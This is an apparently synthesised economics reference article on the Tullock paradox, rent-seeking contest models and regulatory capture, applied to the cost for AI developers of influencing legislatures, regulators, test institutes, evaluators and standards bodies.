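# The Tullock paradox and the cost of capturing AI oversight

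## The Tullock paradox and the bodies that oversee AI

The Tullock paradox is the observation that people who seek favours from government spend very little compared with what the favours are worth. It is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who posed it in 1972. A standard example is the House of Representatives' 1985 vote on a sugar amendment to the farm bill, which the American sugar industry won by 267 votes to 146. The economist Thomas Stratmann later estimated that the industry would have lost, 203 to 210, without contributions from its political action committees, the funds through which interest groups give money to candidates. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) puts the contributions at $192,000 and the value of the subsidy at more than $5 billion over five years. On those figures, each dollar brought the industry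 about $26,000.

Both figures are less certain than they look. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated the $5 billion from a government estimate that consumers transferred $1.1 billion a year to sugar producers and processors between 1989 and 1991. Writers often credit the figure to Stratmann, as the journalist Tim Harford does in a passage that appears in *The Tullock paradox*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The $192,000 also looks like a calculation. Stratmann found that a $3,000 contribution made a yes vote almost certain, and his estimate implies that contributions changed 64 votes. Multiplying the two gives exactly $192,000. That would make it the price of the changed votes, which may not be everything the industry gave. Sugar was also an unusual case, since contributions reversed the result in only two of the ten farm votes Stratmann studied.

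Abler (1991), in *Campaign Contributions and House Voting on Sugar and Dairy Legislation*, disputes the view that contributions buy votes. Money and votes might go together because a group buys the vote of a legislator who would otherwise oppose it, or because it helps to elect one who already agrees with it. Abler found the first effect unimportant and attributed nearly all of the association to the second, which would mean that $3,000 was not the price of a vote.

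### Rents and Tullock's puzzle

In older economic usage, a rent is any payment above what it takes to keep a resource where it is. For example, Econlib, an economics reference site, describes an employee who earns $150,000 but would stay for anything over $130,000. The extra $20,000 is a rent, and it involves no wrongdoing. The literature on political favours uses the word more narrowly, to mean a gain that comes from a public decision rather than from producing something of value. Rent seeking is spending time or money to obtain such a gain. An import licence under a quota provides a rent in this sense, because its holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price. Econlib suggests that "privilege seeking" would be a better name, and Tullock also disliked the term "rent seeking".

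The narrow definition of rent affects how large the paradox is. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to American candidates and parties in 2000, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. But most of that money paid for things the firms had to build, and only the amount above what they needed to build them is rent. Dairy support comes closer to a pure rent. Producers gave $1.3 million in 2000, and the farm act of 2002 brought them price supports worth almost $1 billion. Even in this case, the contributions were little more than a tenth of one per cent of the value of the supports.

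Tullock's work on the puzzle began with the opposite concern. In the 1960s he thought economists were underestimating the waste that monopolies and tariffs cause. Arnold Harberger had calculated in 1954 that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1 per cent of national product, counting only the trades that high prices prevent. He did not count the monopolist's extra profit as a loss, because it moved from customers to owners. Tullock (2003) recalled in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* that he objected because firms use up resources in the struggle for that profit. If a firm can earn $100 by spending $99 to drive out its rivals, it will do so, and its accounts will show a profit of only $1 even though the other $99 has been used up. Three journals rejected his paper making this argument before the *Western Economic Journal* published it in 1967. The economist Anne Krueger coined the term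 "rent seeking" seven years later, apparently without having seen Tullock's paper.

In his 1967 argument, Tullock assumed that contestants together spend about as much as the prize is worth. Economists call the ratio of total spending to the value of the prize dissipation, and it is complete when the two are equal. By 1972 Tullock had noticed that spending in American politics was far below the value at stake. Campaign spending was about $200 million, which at a normal rate of return would have earned donors at most $300 million, while public spending and regulatory costs came to hundreds of billions. His 1980 model of rent seeking as a lottery allowed for incomplete dissipation, but in its simplest form two equal contestants still spend half the value of the prize between them.

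Tullock (1989) stated the problem most plainly in *The Economics of Special Privilege and Rent Seeking*. He wrote that rent seeking went on at an immense scale in every major society, yet the industry producing it was "nowhere near as immense". He was also puzzled that favours usually take a wasteful form. The American farm programme, for example, cost the public many times what it brought farmers.

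Tullock thought both puzzles arose because voters punish open gifts and politicians therefore disguise them. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, retell his example of a city that wants to favour its bus drivers. A visible pay rise would be unpopular, so the city creates demand for drivers by subsidising routes that hardly anyone uses. Much of the money then goes on running empty buses, and only the part that reaches the drivers is worth lobbying for. In his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), the economist Charles Rowley lists two further reasons that Tullock gave, diseconomies of scale in lobbying and the distaste that some people feel for it. Rowley adds that the disguise can cost the public far more than the lobbying does, so favours can be harmful even when little is spent on seeking them.

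Economists now usually offer four explanations for the paradox. First, coalitions of legislators compete to supply favours, so one that asks too much can lose the business to another that asks for less. This is the preferred explanation on Marginal Revolution. Second, each firm has only a small stake in a favour that helps its whole industry, and has reason to let the others pay for it. Third, transaction costs and mistrust lower the price, since nobody can go to court over a broken promise of this kind. Fourth, officials fear public punishment, which keeps favours small or hidden.

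All four assume that favours are for sale and try to explain why they are cheap. But low spending could also mean that little influence is for sale. Ansolabehere and colleagues lean towards this view and regard most campaign giving as a form of political participation, closer to consumption than to investment. If influence is cheap, an overseer facing a rich industry needs strong protection, but if little is for sale, the small sums may be a sign that existing protections are working.

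### Capture and its degrees

The sugar industry needed to win one vote, but a firm that answers to the same overseer year after year can hope for more lasting influence. Capture is the steady shift of an overseer's decisions away from its public purpose and towards a special interest. Some scholars define it more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which might include a single successful lobbying meeting.

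Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test for claims of capture. Anyone alleging it should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Much of the famous evidence for capture fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see matters as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to.

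Capture also comes in degrees. At the mild end, a firm gets a clause worded slightly in its favour, which counts as capture on the stricter definition only if it keeps happening. At the far end, an industry effectively controls the agency. Carpenter and Moss classify capture by its effect on the public. Capture is weak if special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. By this test, even a regulator working entirely for the industry is only weakly captured if its rules still do more good than harm. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suggest that weak capture may be nearly universal and that strong capture is far less common. The distinction also matters for price, because getting a clause softened is very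 different from gaining control of an agency, and the sugar case is evidence about something closer to the first.

Capture can tighten rules as well as loosen them, since an established firm may be able to bear a cost that would sink its rivals. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The theory is named after two groups that gain from a ban on legal alcohol sales. Bootleggers make money from the ban, and Baptists see it as morally right. On this account, large AI developers are the bootleggers and sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and together they could win rules that small developers cannot afford to follow. Leading developers do face the kind of competition that would give them a motive to seek such rules. However, the institute does not identify an AI rule that came about this way, and it uses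 the argument to support its preferred policy, private governance. That policy would shift the problem to private evaluators and standards bodies, which firms can also try to influence.

Capture that tightens rules is hard to identify from the outside. Large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rule would explain its stability equally well. *reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes companies that warn of capture to defeat a regulation they dislike. So neither a firm's support for a rule nor its complaints about one are enough to show whose interests the rule serves.

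### The overseers in late 2026

An overseer here means any body whose judgement constrains AI developers. The five main kinds have very different powers.

| Kind of overseer | Example | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | United States Congress | What the law requires of developers, whether federal law overrides state law, and how much money agencies receive |
| Regulator | The European Commission's AI Office | Whether providers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act; the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
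| Government test institute | The UK's AI Security Institute | Which risks to test for and what to report; it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release |
| Private evaluator | METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided | What its reports conclude about a model or a developer's safety case; the developer decides what to do about them |
| Standards body | The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations | The technical text of European standards; once the Commission has formally accepted a standard, a firm that follows it gets a legal presumption of compliance |

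Most of the evidence for the paradox is about campaign money, and Congress is the only one of these examples whose members need it. State legislatures also consider AI legislation, and the R Street Institute puts the number of AI-related bills there at over 1,500 in a single year. A firm that wanted to lawfully sway the officials, researchers and committee members in the other four rows would more likely offer staff time, information, access or the prospect of a job, none of which appears in a register of political donations.

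The stakes are large enough for the question to matter. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the top European fine would be €1.5 billion, somewhat more than American consumers transferred to the whole sugar industry in a year. Decisions further down the table carry no fine, but they can determine whether a firm faces one. If a standards committee picks an easier test, it changes what every firm using the standard must do to comply.

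AI overseers may be more vulnerable to capture than most regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* points to rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and the gap between what those companies know and what their regulators know. Policymakers who recognise this gap look for expertise, and much of it is inside the firms they mean to regulate. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, find that industry already has extensive influence over American discussion of general-purpose AI. They also consider industry participation an important part of making policy, so influence alone cannot be the measure of capture. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, describes how companies and countries use different regulatory tools strategically against one another, so a developer that fails to persuade one government may still gain from another's decisions.

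If favours from legislators have been cheap, favourable decisions from AI overseers may be cheap too, but this is an inference from several literatures, not an established finding. Research on rent seeking provides prices, mostly from American campaign finance. Research on capture examines what happens inside agencies, and its cases are railways, airlines and textile mills. Studies of AI policy describe how developers exert influence but seldom estimate the cost. The inference also assumes that the sugar industry and others like it were really buying something, and it could fail if they were not.

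## How the price of a favour is set

Economists first expected favours to be expensive because they thought of seeking one as a business that anyone could enter, with newcomers arriving until nobody could expect more than an ordinary return. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, by the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), applied this reasoning to monopolies. In his model, firms keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the monopoly. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The winner gets back ten times its outlay and seems to have got a bargain, but the ten firms together have spent the full $1 million.

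Posner thought this explained why the costs of seeking a monopoly are so hard to see. Most of the money goes on failed attempts, such as lobbying campaigns or applications for bank charters, so anyone who looks only at the winner will miss it. Hidden losers could explain a favour worth ten times what the winner spent, but they cannot plausibly explain the sugar vote, in which each dollar of contributions yielded about $26,000 of subsidy. On Posner's assumptions, that would take roughly 26,000 evenly matched contestants, each spending as much as the sugar industry did.

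Firms may also use up a rent outside politics. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American air fares, kept them about 66 per cent above the competitive level, on Posner's average of several estimates. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service until the added cost had absorbed the extra profit. An airline that foresaw this would have valued the regulation at much less than it cost passengers. A firm will pay only for the profit it expects to keep, so part of the paradox may come from measuring a favour by what the public loses.

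### Tullock's contest

Tullock's 1980 lottery model derives contestants' spending from what each of them stands to gain. If contestant i spends xᵢ, that contestant's chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where n is the number of contestants and r measures how strongly the outcome responds to spending. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. A firm that holds 60 per cent of the tickets has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the losers get no refund.

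Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $100 million to each, with r at 1. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own spending, each spends $25 million. Each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 million, so its expected profit is $25 million. If one firm raised its spending to $30 million, it would win 54.5 per cent of the time, but its expected profit would fall to about $24.5 million. Cutting its spending to $20 million would also leave it slightly worse off.

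Hillman and Ursprung give the general solution for n contestants with equal stakes, in which dissipation is r(n − 1)/n. When r is 1, dissipation rises from 50 per cent with two rivals to 90 per cent with ten, and approaches Posner's result as more join. Predicted spending is therefore somewhat lower than Posner's, but still far above the American figures, which are small fractions of one per cent.

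A lower r reduces spending. At 0.5, two equal rivals together spend a quarter of the prize, and any number of rivals would together spend no more than half. The dairy producers' contributions in 2000 were little more than a tenth of one per cent of the support they won. For two equal rivals to spend that small a share, r would have to be about 0.003. At that level, a rival that doubled its spending would raise its chance of winning from 50 per cent to less than 50.1 per cent. Firms would spend little because money bought little influence.

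The formula fails if r is too high. With two rivals the limit is 2. Above that, each would have to spend more than its chance of winning is worth, so a sensible contestant would sometimes stay out. In Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox*, the legal economist Francesco Parisi uses this case to explain low political spending. If large outlays are disproportionately effective and nobody has to take part, some valuable favours will go unclaimed because everyone fears an expensive fight. That could explain why nobody pursues some favours, but it is less helpful for sugar and dairy, where the industries pursued the favour, got it and still spent little.

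The chance of winning responds most strongly to spending in an all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins and the others lose whatever they spent. A rival can beat any fixed outlay by spending slightly more, so contestants have to vary their outlays unpredictably. If the prize is worth the same to each of them, their total spending averages its full value, however many take part. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate that total spending exceeds the prize half the time with two contestants, and that this share approaches 44 per cent as the number of contestants grows without limit.

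### Unequal stakes

The prediction of high spending depends heavily on the assumption that contestants have equal stakes. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, work out what happens without it. With two rivals and r at 1, total spending is

V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two stakes. The result is always below the smaller stake. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes, and both sides spend the same fraction of what they stand to gain.

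If a firm has $10 billion at stake in an overseer's decision and its opponent has $50 million at stake, together they spend about $49.8 million. The firm spends nearly all of this, which is about 0.5 per cent of its stake, and wins 99.5 per cent of the time. The opponent spends about $250,000. If it doubled that, its chance of winning would rise from about 0.5 to about 1 per cent, but the improvement would be worth slightly less than it cost.

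| Firm's stake | Opponent's stake | Total spending | Firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $909 million | 90.9% |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $49.8 million | 99.5% |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $50.0 million | 99.95% |

When the firm has much more at stake than its opponent, total spending depends mostly on the opponent's stake. Doubling that stake nearly doubles spending, but raising the firm's stake from $10 billion to $100 billion barely changes it. So if AI developers' stake in oversight grows much larger while their opponents' does not, this model predicts that total spending will barely rise and that the developers will be more likely to win.

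An all-pay auction gives an even lower figure for the same two parties, although it leads to complete dissipation between equals. The firm never needs to spend more than $50 million, because its opponent never will. The firm spends $25 million on average and wins 99.75 per cent of the time. The opponent stays out 99.5 per cent of the time, so total spending averages about $25.1 million.

Adding contestants does not always increase spending. In the lottery version, a newcomer joins only if its stake exceeds the others' total spending. A second opponent with $40 million at stake would therefore stay out of the $10 billion firm's contest. A rival firm with $10 billion at stake on the other side would join, raising total spending to $5 billion and causing the original opponent to give up. The model therefore predicts modest spending when AI developers all want the same lighter rule, and very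 heavy spending when they fight over a rule that would help one at another's expense.

Under the model, the sugar industry's $192,000 would imply that the other side behaved as if it had only about $192,000 at stake, but American consumers were losing $1.1 billion a year. The two figures are compatible only if a large group fights much less hard than its combined losses would justify, as it may when each member leaves the effort to the others.

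Hillman and Long also describe conditions that keep spending low whatever the stakes. If the law caps each contestant's spending in an all-pay auction, and the cap is low enough, everyone spends the cap. Total spending then depends on the cap and the number of contestants, so it can't be used to estimate what the prize is worth. Contestants who don't know how many rivals they face spend less than those who do, provided that each extra dollar has less effect than the one before.

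Low spending in a contest can therefore come from a weak opponent or from a very low r. A firm facing a weak opponent gets a valuable decision cheaply, but when r is very low it gets almost nothing for its money. The amount spent could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence on whether decisions change when spending does.

### Laffont and Tirole's model

In a contest, firms spend money on lobbyists and campaigns, and nobody with power over the decision names a price. But many favours depend on one official or a small committee, who could ask for something in return. Posner argued that bribery does not remove the waste, because it moves the profit from the firm to the official, and people then spend time and money competing for the official's post. For the firm, though, a bargain can be much cheaper than a contest, because it only has to give the official enough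 to agree, which may be far less than the favour is worth.

The standard model of such a bargain comes from Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1991). In the model, Congress sets the terms for a regulated monopoly and the agency that oversees it. The firm's technology may be efficient or inefficient. If it is efficient and Congress does not know, the firm can pose as inefficient and keep a profit for little effort. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient. It can report the proof to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. The agency's silence is therefore worth as much to an efficient firm as the profit the firm would lose if the truth came out.

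In the model, buying the agency's silence with something it values at $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is the loss in transfer. Laffont and Tirole give several reasons for this loss. A cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, officials would rather have the money than the entertainment it pays for, and favouring a special interest conflicts with their concern for public service. The share of each dollar that reaches the agency as value is k = 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the firm has to spend $2 to provide $1 of value, so k is one half.

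To prevent collusion, Congress can reward the agency for reporting what it finds. The reward works if

(1 + λ) × reward ≥ the firm's stake

Suppose the firm would lose $10 million if the agency reported the truth, and λ is 1. A reward of $5 million for reporting truthfully is enough, because the firm would have to spend $10 million to match it. If the law made transfers harder and raised λ to 4, a reward of $2 million would be enough. Anything that makes influence less efficient for the firm therefore reduces what the public has to pay for honest reporting.

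Congress can also reduce the firm's stake by moving the contract closer to one that simply reimburses costs, so that an efficient firm gains less from hiding its efficiency. But an inefficient firm then has less reason to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole find that the best policy combines a smaller stake with a reward for the agency.

Under that policy the firm never pays a bribe, but the possibility of one still raises the agency's pay, weakens the firm's incentives and, in some cases, increases the price customers pay. Laffont and Tirole suggest that visible attempts at capture are probably only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part is the rules that exist to prevent them. A researcher who counted payments in their model would find none, even though the firm had a great deal at stake.

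The model also implies that an interest group has more power when it wants the agency to conceal something. This matters for private AI evaluators because a developer may gain if a report omits a finding about a dangerous capability. The comparison is imperfect because Congress in the model wants to serve the public and knows exactly how much the firm has at stake. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that real legislators can themselves be influenced. An AI evaluator may also work for the developer it tests and have nobody in Congress's position to reward it for reporting.

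### The floor and the ceiling

The following frame is a synthesis made for this reference. It takes the discount k from Laffont and Tirole and adds ordinary reasoning about risk. The official's floor price is the least that would compensate for granting the favour:

floor = qL + m

Here q is the chance of detection, L is what the official would lose if detected, and m is the cost to the official's conscience and policy aims. The firm's ceiling price is the most it could offer without expecting a loss:

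ceiling = k × d × V

V is the firm's stake, d is the chance that the official delivers the favour and it lasts, and k is the share of each dollar that reaches the official as value. A bargain is possible only if the price ceiling is at least as high as the price floor. Both are measured as value to the official, so the firm spends the price divided by k.

The k in this frame is narrower than λ in Laffont and Tirole's model, which includes the official's legal risk and sense of public duty. This frame already counts those in the floor, so counting them again in k would overstate the price of influence. Here k covers only the loss from paying in a form that is worth less to the official than it costs the firm, such as a $10,000 conference trip for which the official would have paid only $3,000.

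The two prices can be far apart. Suppose an official has a 5 per cent chance of detection, would lose $2 million if detected, and puts the cost to conscience and policy aims at $50,000. The floor is 0.05 × $2 million + $50,000, or $150,000. Suppose also that the firm has $1 billion at stake, that 30 cents of each dollar reaches the official as value, and that the favour has a 20 per cent chance of being delivered and lasting. The ceiling is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $60 million, which is 400 times the floor.

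These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why punishing officials may not be enough when stakes are high. Even if detection were certain, the floor would rise only to $2.05 million. Reducing the stake would work better. With the other numbers unchanged, the ceiling would fall below the original floor once the firm had less than $2.5 million at stake. Punishing the firm would also help. The simple formula leaves out what the firm would lose if caught. If that loss were $1 billion, a 5 per cent chance of detection would lower the ceiling from $60 million to $45 million.

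### Where the price falls

Bargaining power determines whether the official gets $150,000, $60 million or something in between. If the firm can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer just over $150,000 of value, which costs it $500,000, or 0.05 per cent of its stake. If the two sides split the gain equally, the official gets about $30 million of value and the firm spends about $100 million, or 10 per cent of its stake. Only the first outcome looks like the Tullock paradox. A low minimum price is therefore not enough to explain low spending, because a sole official who knew what the favour was worth could hold out for far more.

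Competition can move the price in either direction. Rivalry among officials who could grant the same favour pushes it towards the floor. If one official has a single licence to award and several firms want it, the firms bid against one another and the price moves towards the ceiling. Firms seeking an industry-wide favour have no reason to outbid one another, since they all want the same rule.

The frame assumes that the firm pays before it knows whether the favour will last, which is why d lowers the ceiling. Paying afterwards would reduce the firm's risk, but the official would have to trust it to pay. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that this is why firms may prefer to offer a well-paid future job instead of a hidden payment. Other officials can see whom the firm hires, so a firm that rewards lenient regulators builds a reputation for keeping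 its promises. A job offer may also be less likely to be punished than a bribe, and more of its cost may reach the official as value, so it could both lower the floor and raise the ceiling.

The hardest quantity to measure is m, and it may matter most. For an official who already believes that the favour is good policy, m is negative, and the floor may be zero or lower. The firm then needs to pay nothing, and any money it does give may be help for an ally, which is how Abler interpreted most of the association between contributions and farm votes. In the illustrative case, an official whose m was above $59.9 million would have a floor higher than the firm's ceiling, so the firm would not pay enough to buy the favour. Some officials would refuse any sum, which amounts to an m without limit. A register of payments would show no difference between an official who agreed with the firm from the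 start and was paid nothing and one who could not be bought.

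## Whether low political spending means that influence is cheap

Low political spending may mean that favours are cheap or that few are for sale, and capture is cheap only in the first case. Most research on whether decisions change with spending is about the United States Congress.

### Contributions as participation

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that political contributions buy little influence, and their first evidence is that most of the money comes from individuals. Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion for the American elections of 2000. About $2.4 billion of it came from 21 million people, who gave an average of $115 each and were unlikely to expect a subsidy in return. Companies also gave less than investors expecting a high return would have given. A political action committee (PAC) could legally give a candidate $10,000 over two years, but the average contribution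 was $1,700 and only 4 per cent came near the limit. Forty per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had no PAC. If $200,000 could reliably buy anything like the sugar subsidy, far more firms should have been trying.

Campaign spending also rises with personal income, as charitable giving does. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, spending per head grew roughly in line with income per head. After allowing for income, the size of a state's budget made no detectable difference to spending, though it ought to matter if donors are buying a share of that budget. Top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 per cent of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04 per cent of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns.

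Contributions also seem to have little effect on how members of Congress vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of the question. In about three tests out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support. They also analyzed the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. A member who always voted with the Chamber scored 100. In their simplest analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat changed it by more than 30. When they compared members only with their own records in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

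Results like these can hide real influence. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that groups may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt and nothing to those already on their side. Money could then win votes even if the members who receive it look no more supportive than the others. Comparing each member with their own past record does not fully solve this, because a group may give more in years when the member is wavering.

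Votes also come late in the legislative process. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed 538 energy proposals through Congress in 2007 and 2008 and found that 72 per cent never reached the floor of either chamber. A study of votes would miss the influence of a firm that got a proposal dropped or reworded in committee.

Contributions are also a small part of political spending. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through PACs. *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) found that limits on contributions push corporate money into other channels such as lobbying. Even the lobbying register is incomplete. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rises by 10 to 20 per cent when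 former congressional officials join them without registering as lobbyists.

Share prices offer a check that does not depend on votes, since investors should notice if political spending brings in large profits. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the political scientist Anthony Fowler and two co-authors report that, on average, firms do not benefit when a candidate they funded wins. But Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, looked at close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, and found that firms that had backed the winner did better than firms that had backed the loser, by 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of their market value. Close special elections are rare, so a few contests could have a large effect on that estimate.

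Investors seem to distinguish between contributions and lobbying. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examines rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving and finds no apparent effect on the affected firms' share prices. But *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, reports that when Congress tightened the rules on lobbying in 2007, firms that lobbied lost 0.7 per cent of their value over three days and 1.4 per cent over 21 days. A company worth $10 billion would have lost $70 million to $140 million. The case that companies can buy little influence is therefore stronger for contributions than for lobbying.

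### The tax holiday of 2004

A well-known estimate of the return to lobbying comes from the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which gave companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35 per cent. Tax returns are confidential, so outside researchers normally cannot see what a tax law saves a company, but firms disclosed the effects of this tax break in their audited accounts. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the savings with what the firms had spent on lobbying for the provision and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar, or 22,000 per cent.

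Ninety-three large multinationals spent $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion, according to a press report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009). Stephen Mazza, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to measure.

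The savings figure is fairly reliable, although firms could have put off paying some of the tax anyway by leaving their profits abroad. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from lobbying. Dividing $62 billion by $283 million credits lobbying with the whole tax break, as if Congress would certainly have rejected it otherwise. Yet the expected savings would have covered what the firms spent on lobbying even if it had raised the law's chance of passing by only half a percentage point.

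### Why average returns mislead

Suppose a firm can spend $5 million on a campaign for a decision worth $1 billion, and the campaign raises the chance of success from 20 to 21 per cent. One percentage point of $1 billion is $10 million, so the firm can expect $2 back for each dollar it spends. If it wins, though, an observer will see a $1 billion gain on $5 million of spending, a return of 200 to 1.

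Two errors produce the larger figure. Both are easier to see with 100 such campaigns, which together cost $500 million. On average 21 succeed, but 20 would have succeeded without any spending.

| What a researcher counts | Gain | Spending | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns only | $21 billion | $105 million | 200 to 1 |
| All campaigns, with every success credited to spending | $21 billion | $500 million | 42 to 1 |
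| All campaigns, with only the extra success credited to spending | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 to 1 |

Leaving out the failures raises the apparent return from 42 to 200. Crediting spending with decisions that would have gone the firm's way anyway raises it from 2 to 42, which is the proportionally larger error in this example. The tax holiday estimate could contain both errors, because the researchers chose a law that had passed and credited lobbying with all the savings.

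Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) studied the same tax holiday with a better method in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*. Firms with the most to save had the most reason to lobby, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. They used a two-stage statistical model to reduce this problem and found that, for the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. That ratio is about a seventh of the earlier one but still very high. However, every firm in the sample was responding to a law that had passed, so the figure cannot show how much lobbying helped to pass it.

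A firm decides whether to spend more by looking at the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would bring. It can't work this out from the average return, even a correct one, because the first meeting with a committee's staff may be worth a great deal and the twentieth almost nothing. A firm can therefore sensibly stop increasing its spending while its average return is still high.

### How far lobbying changes the odds

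Kang's study estimates how much lobbying changes a proposal's chance of becoming law, which the tax holiday research leaves out. It covers four coalitions of energy interests: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 proposals in the study, or 8.4 per cent. Lobbying reports show each firm's total spending but not how it divided the money among proposals. Kang therefore built a model in which each coalition spends on a proposal until one more dollar would bring an expected gain of one dollar. Kang then fitted the model to data on who lobbied on each proposal and which proposals passed.

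On average, lobbying changed a proposal's chance of enactment by about 0.05 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.4. The average was small mostly because money had little effect even without opposition, and partly because rival coalitions offset each other. Where both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their combined effect cancelled out.

Lobbying was still profitable because the proposals were worth so much. Kang estimates that the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to a coalition and that the average return was 137 to 152 per cent after costs, or roughly $2.40 to $2.50 back for each dollar. That is close to the 2 to 1 in the example above and far below 220 to 1.

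The estimates also suggest why firms do not spend more. If a proposal had no chance of passing without lobbying and nobody else lobbied on it, $66,000 of support would raise its chance by 0.017 percentage points. At the coal coalition's average value of $802 million per proposal, that increase is worth about $136,000, about twice the cost. Spending $3 million would raise the chance by only 0.05 points, worth about $401,000, so the coalition would lose most of what it spent. By these estimates, even a stake of $802 million justifies only a small lobbying budget, so a small budget does not show that the coalition could have bought the law for that amount.

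Spending against a proposal may be more effective than spending for it. Kang estimates that $3 million spent against a proposal that was otherwise certain to pass would cut its chance of passing by about 1.2 percentage points. The statistical range for that figure includes zero, and the difference between support and opposition disappears in another version of the model. However, Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research that gives the idea some support. The research found that lobbying on the American climate bill of 2009 was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose from the bill than from firms that expected to gain. If AI policy works the same way, a developer that wants to stop a new rule will get more for its money than one that wants a rule to burden its rivals.

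Kang's model assumes that the last dollar spent on lobbying just pays for itself, so it can't be used to test whether firms spend too little. It also predicts that about four of the 78 proposals on which no coalition lobbied would pass, but none did, so it may understate the effect of lobbying. The model starts when a member of Congress introduces a proposal, so it excludes lobbying that keeps an idea out of every bill or gets a favourable proposal written. It also excludes any effect of money that a group only threatens to spend.

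In Kang's study, the average return on lobbying is well above what firms earn on ordinary investments, so lobbyists could apparently charge much more than they do. Kang suspects that something keeps the market from working freely, such as limited access to politicians. Both explanations of low spending may therefore be partly true. A dollar changes very little, but when the stake is large enough, that small change is worth more than the dollar.

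### The weight of public welfare in trade policy

Another approach is to infer the price of influence from a government's trade policy decisions. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested a model in which a government values both the country's economic welfare and the contributions it receives. They estimated the weights that best explained which American industries were protected from imports in 1983 by quotas and other non-tariff barriers. The weights were about 0.98 for welfare and 0.02 for contributions. A government with those weights would accept $1 of damage to the economy only for about $49 in contributions.

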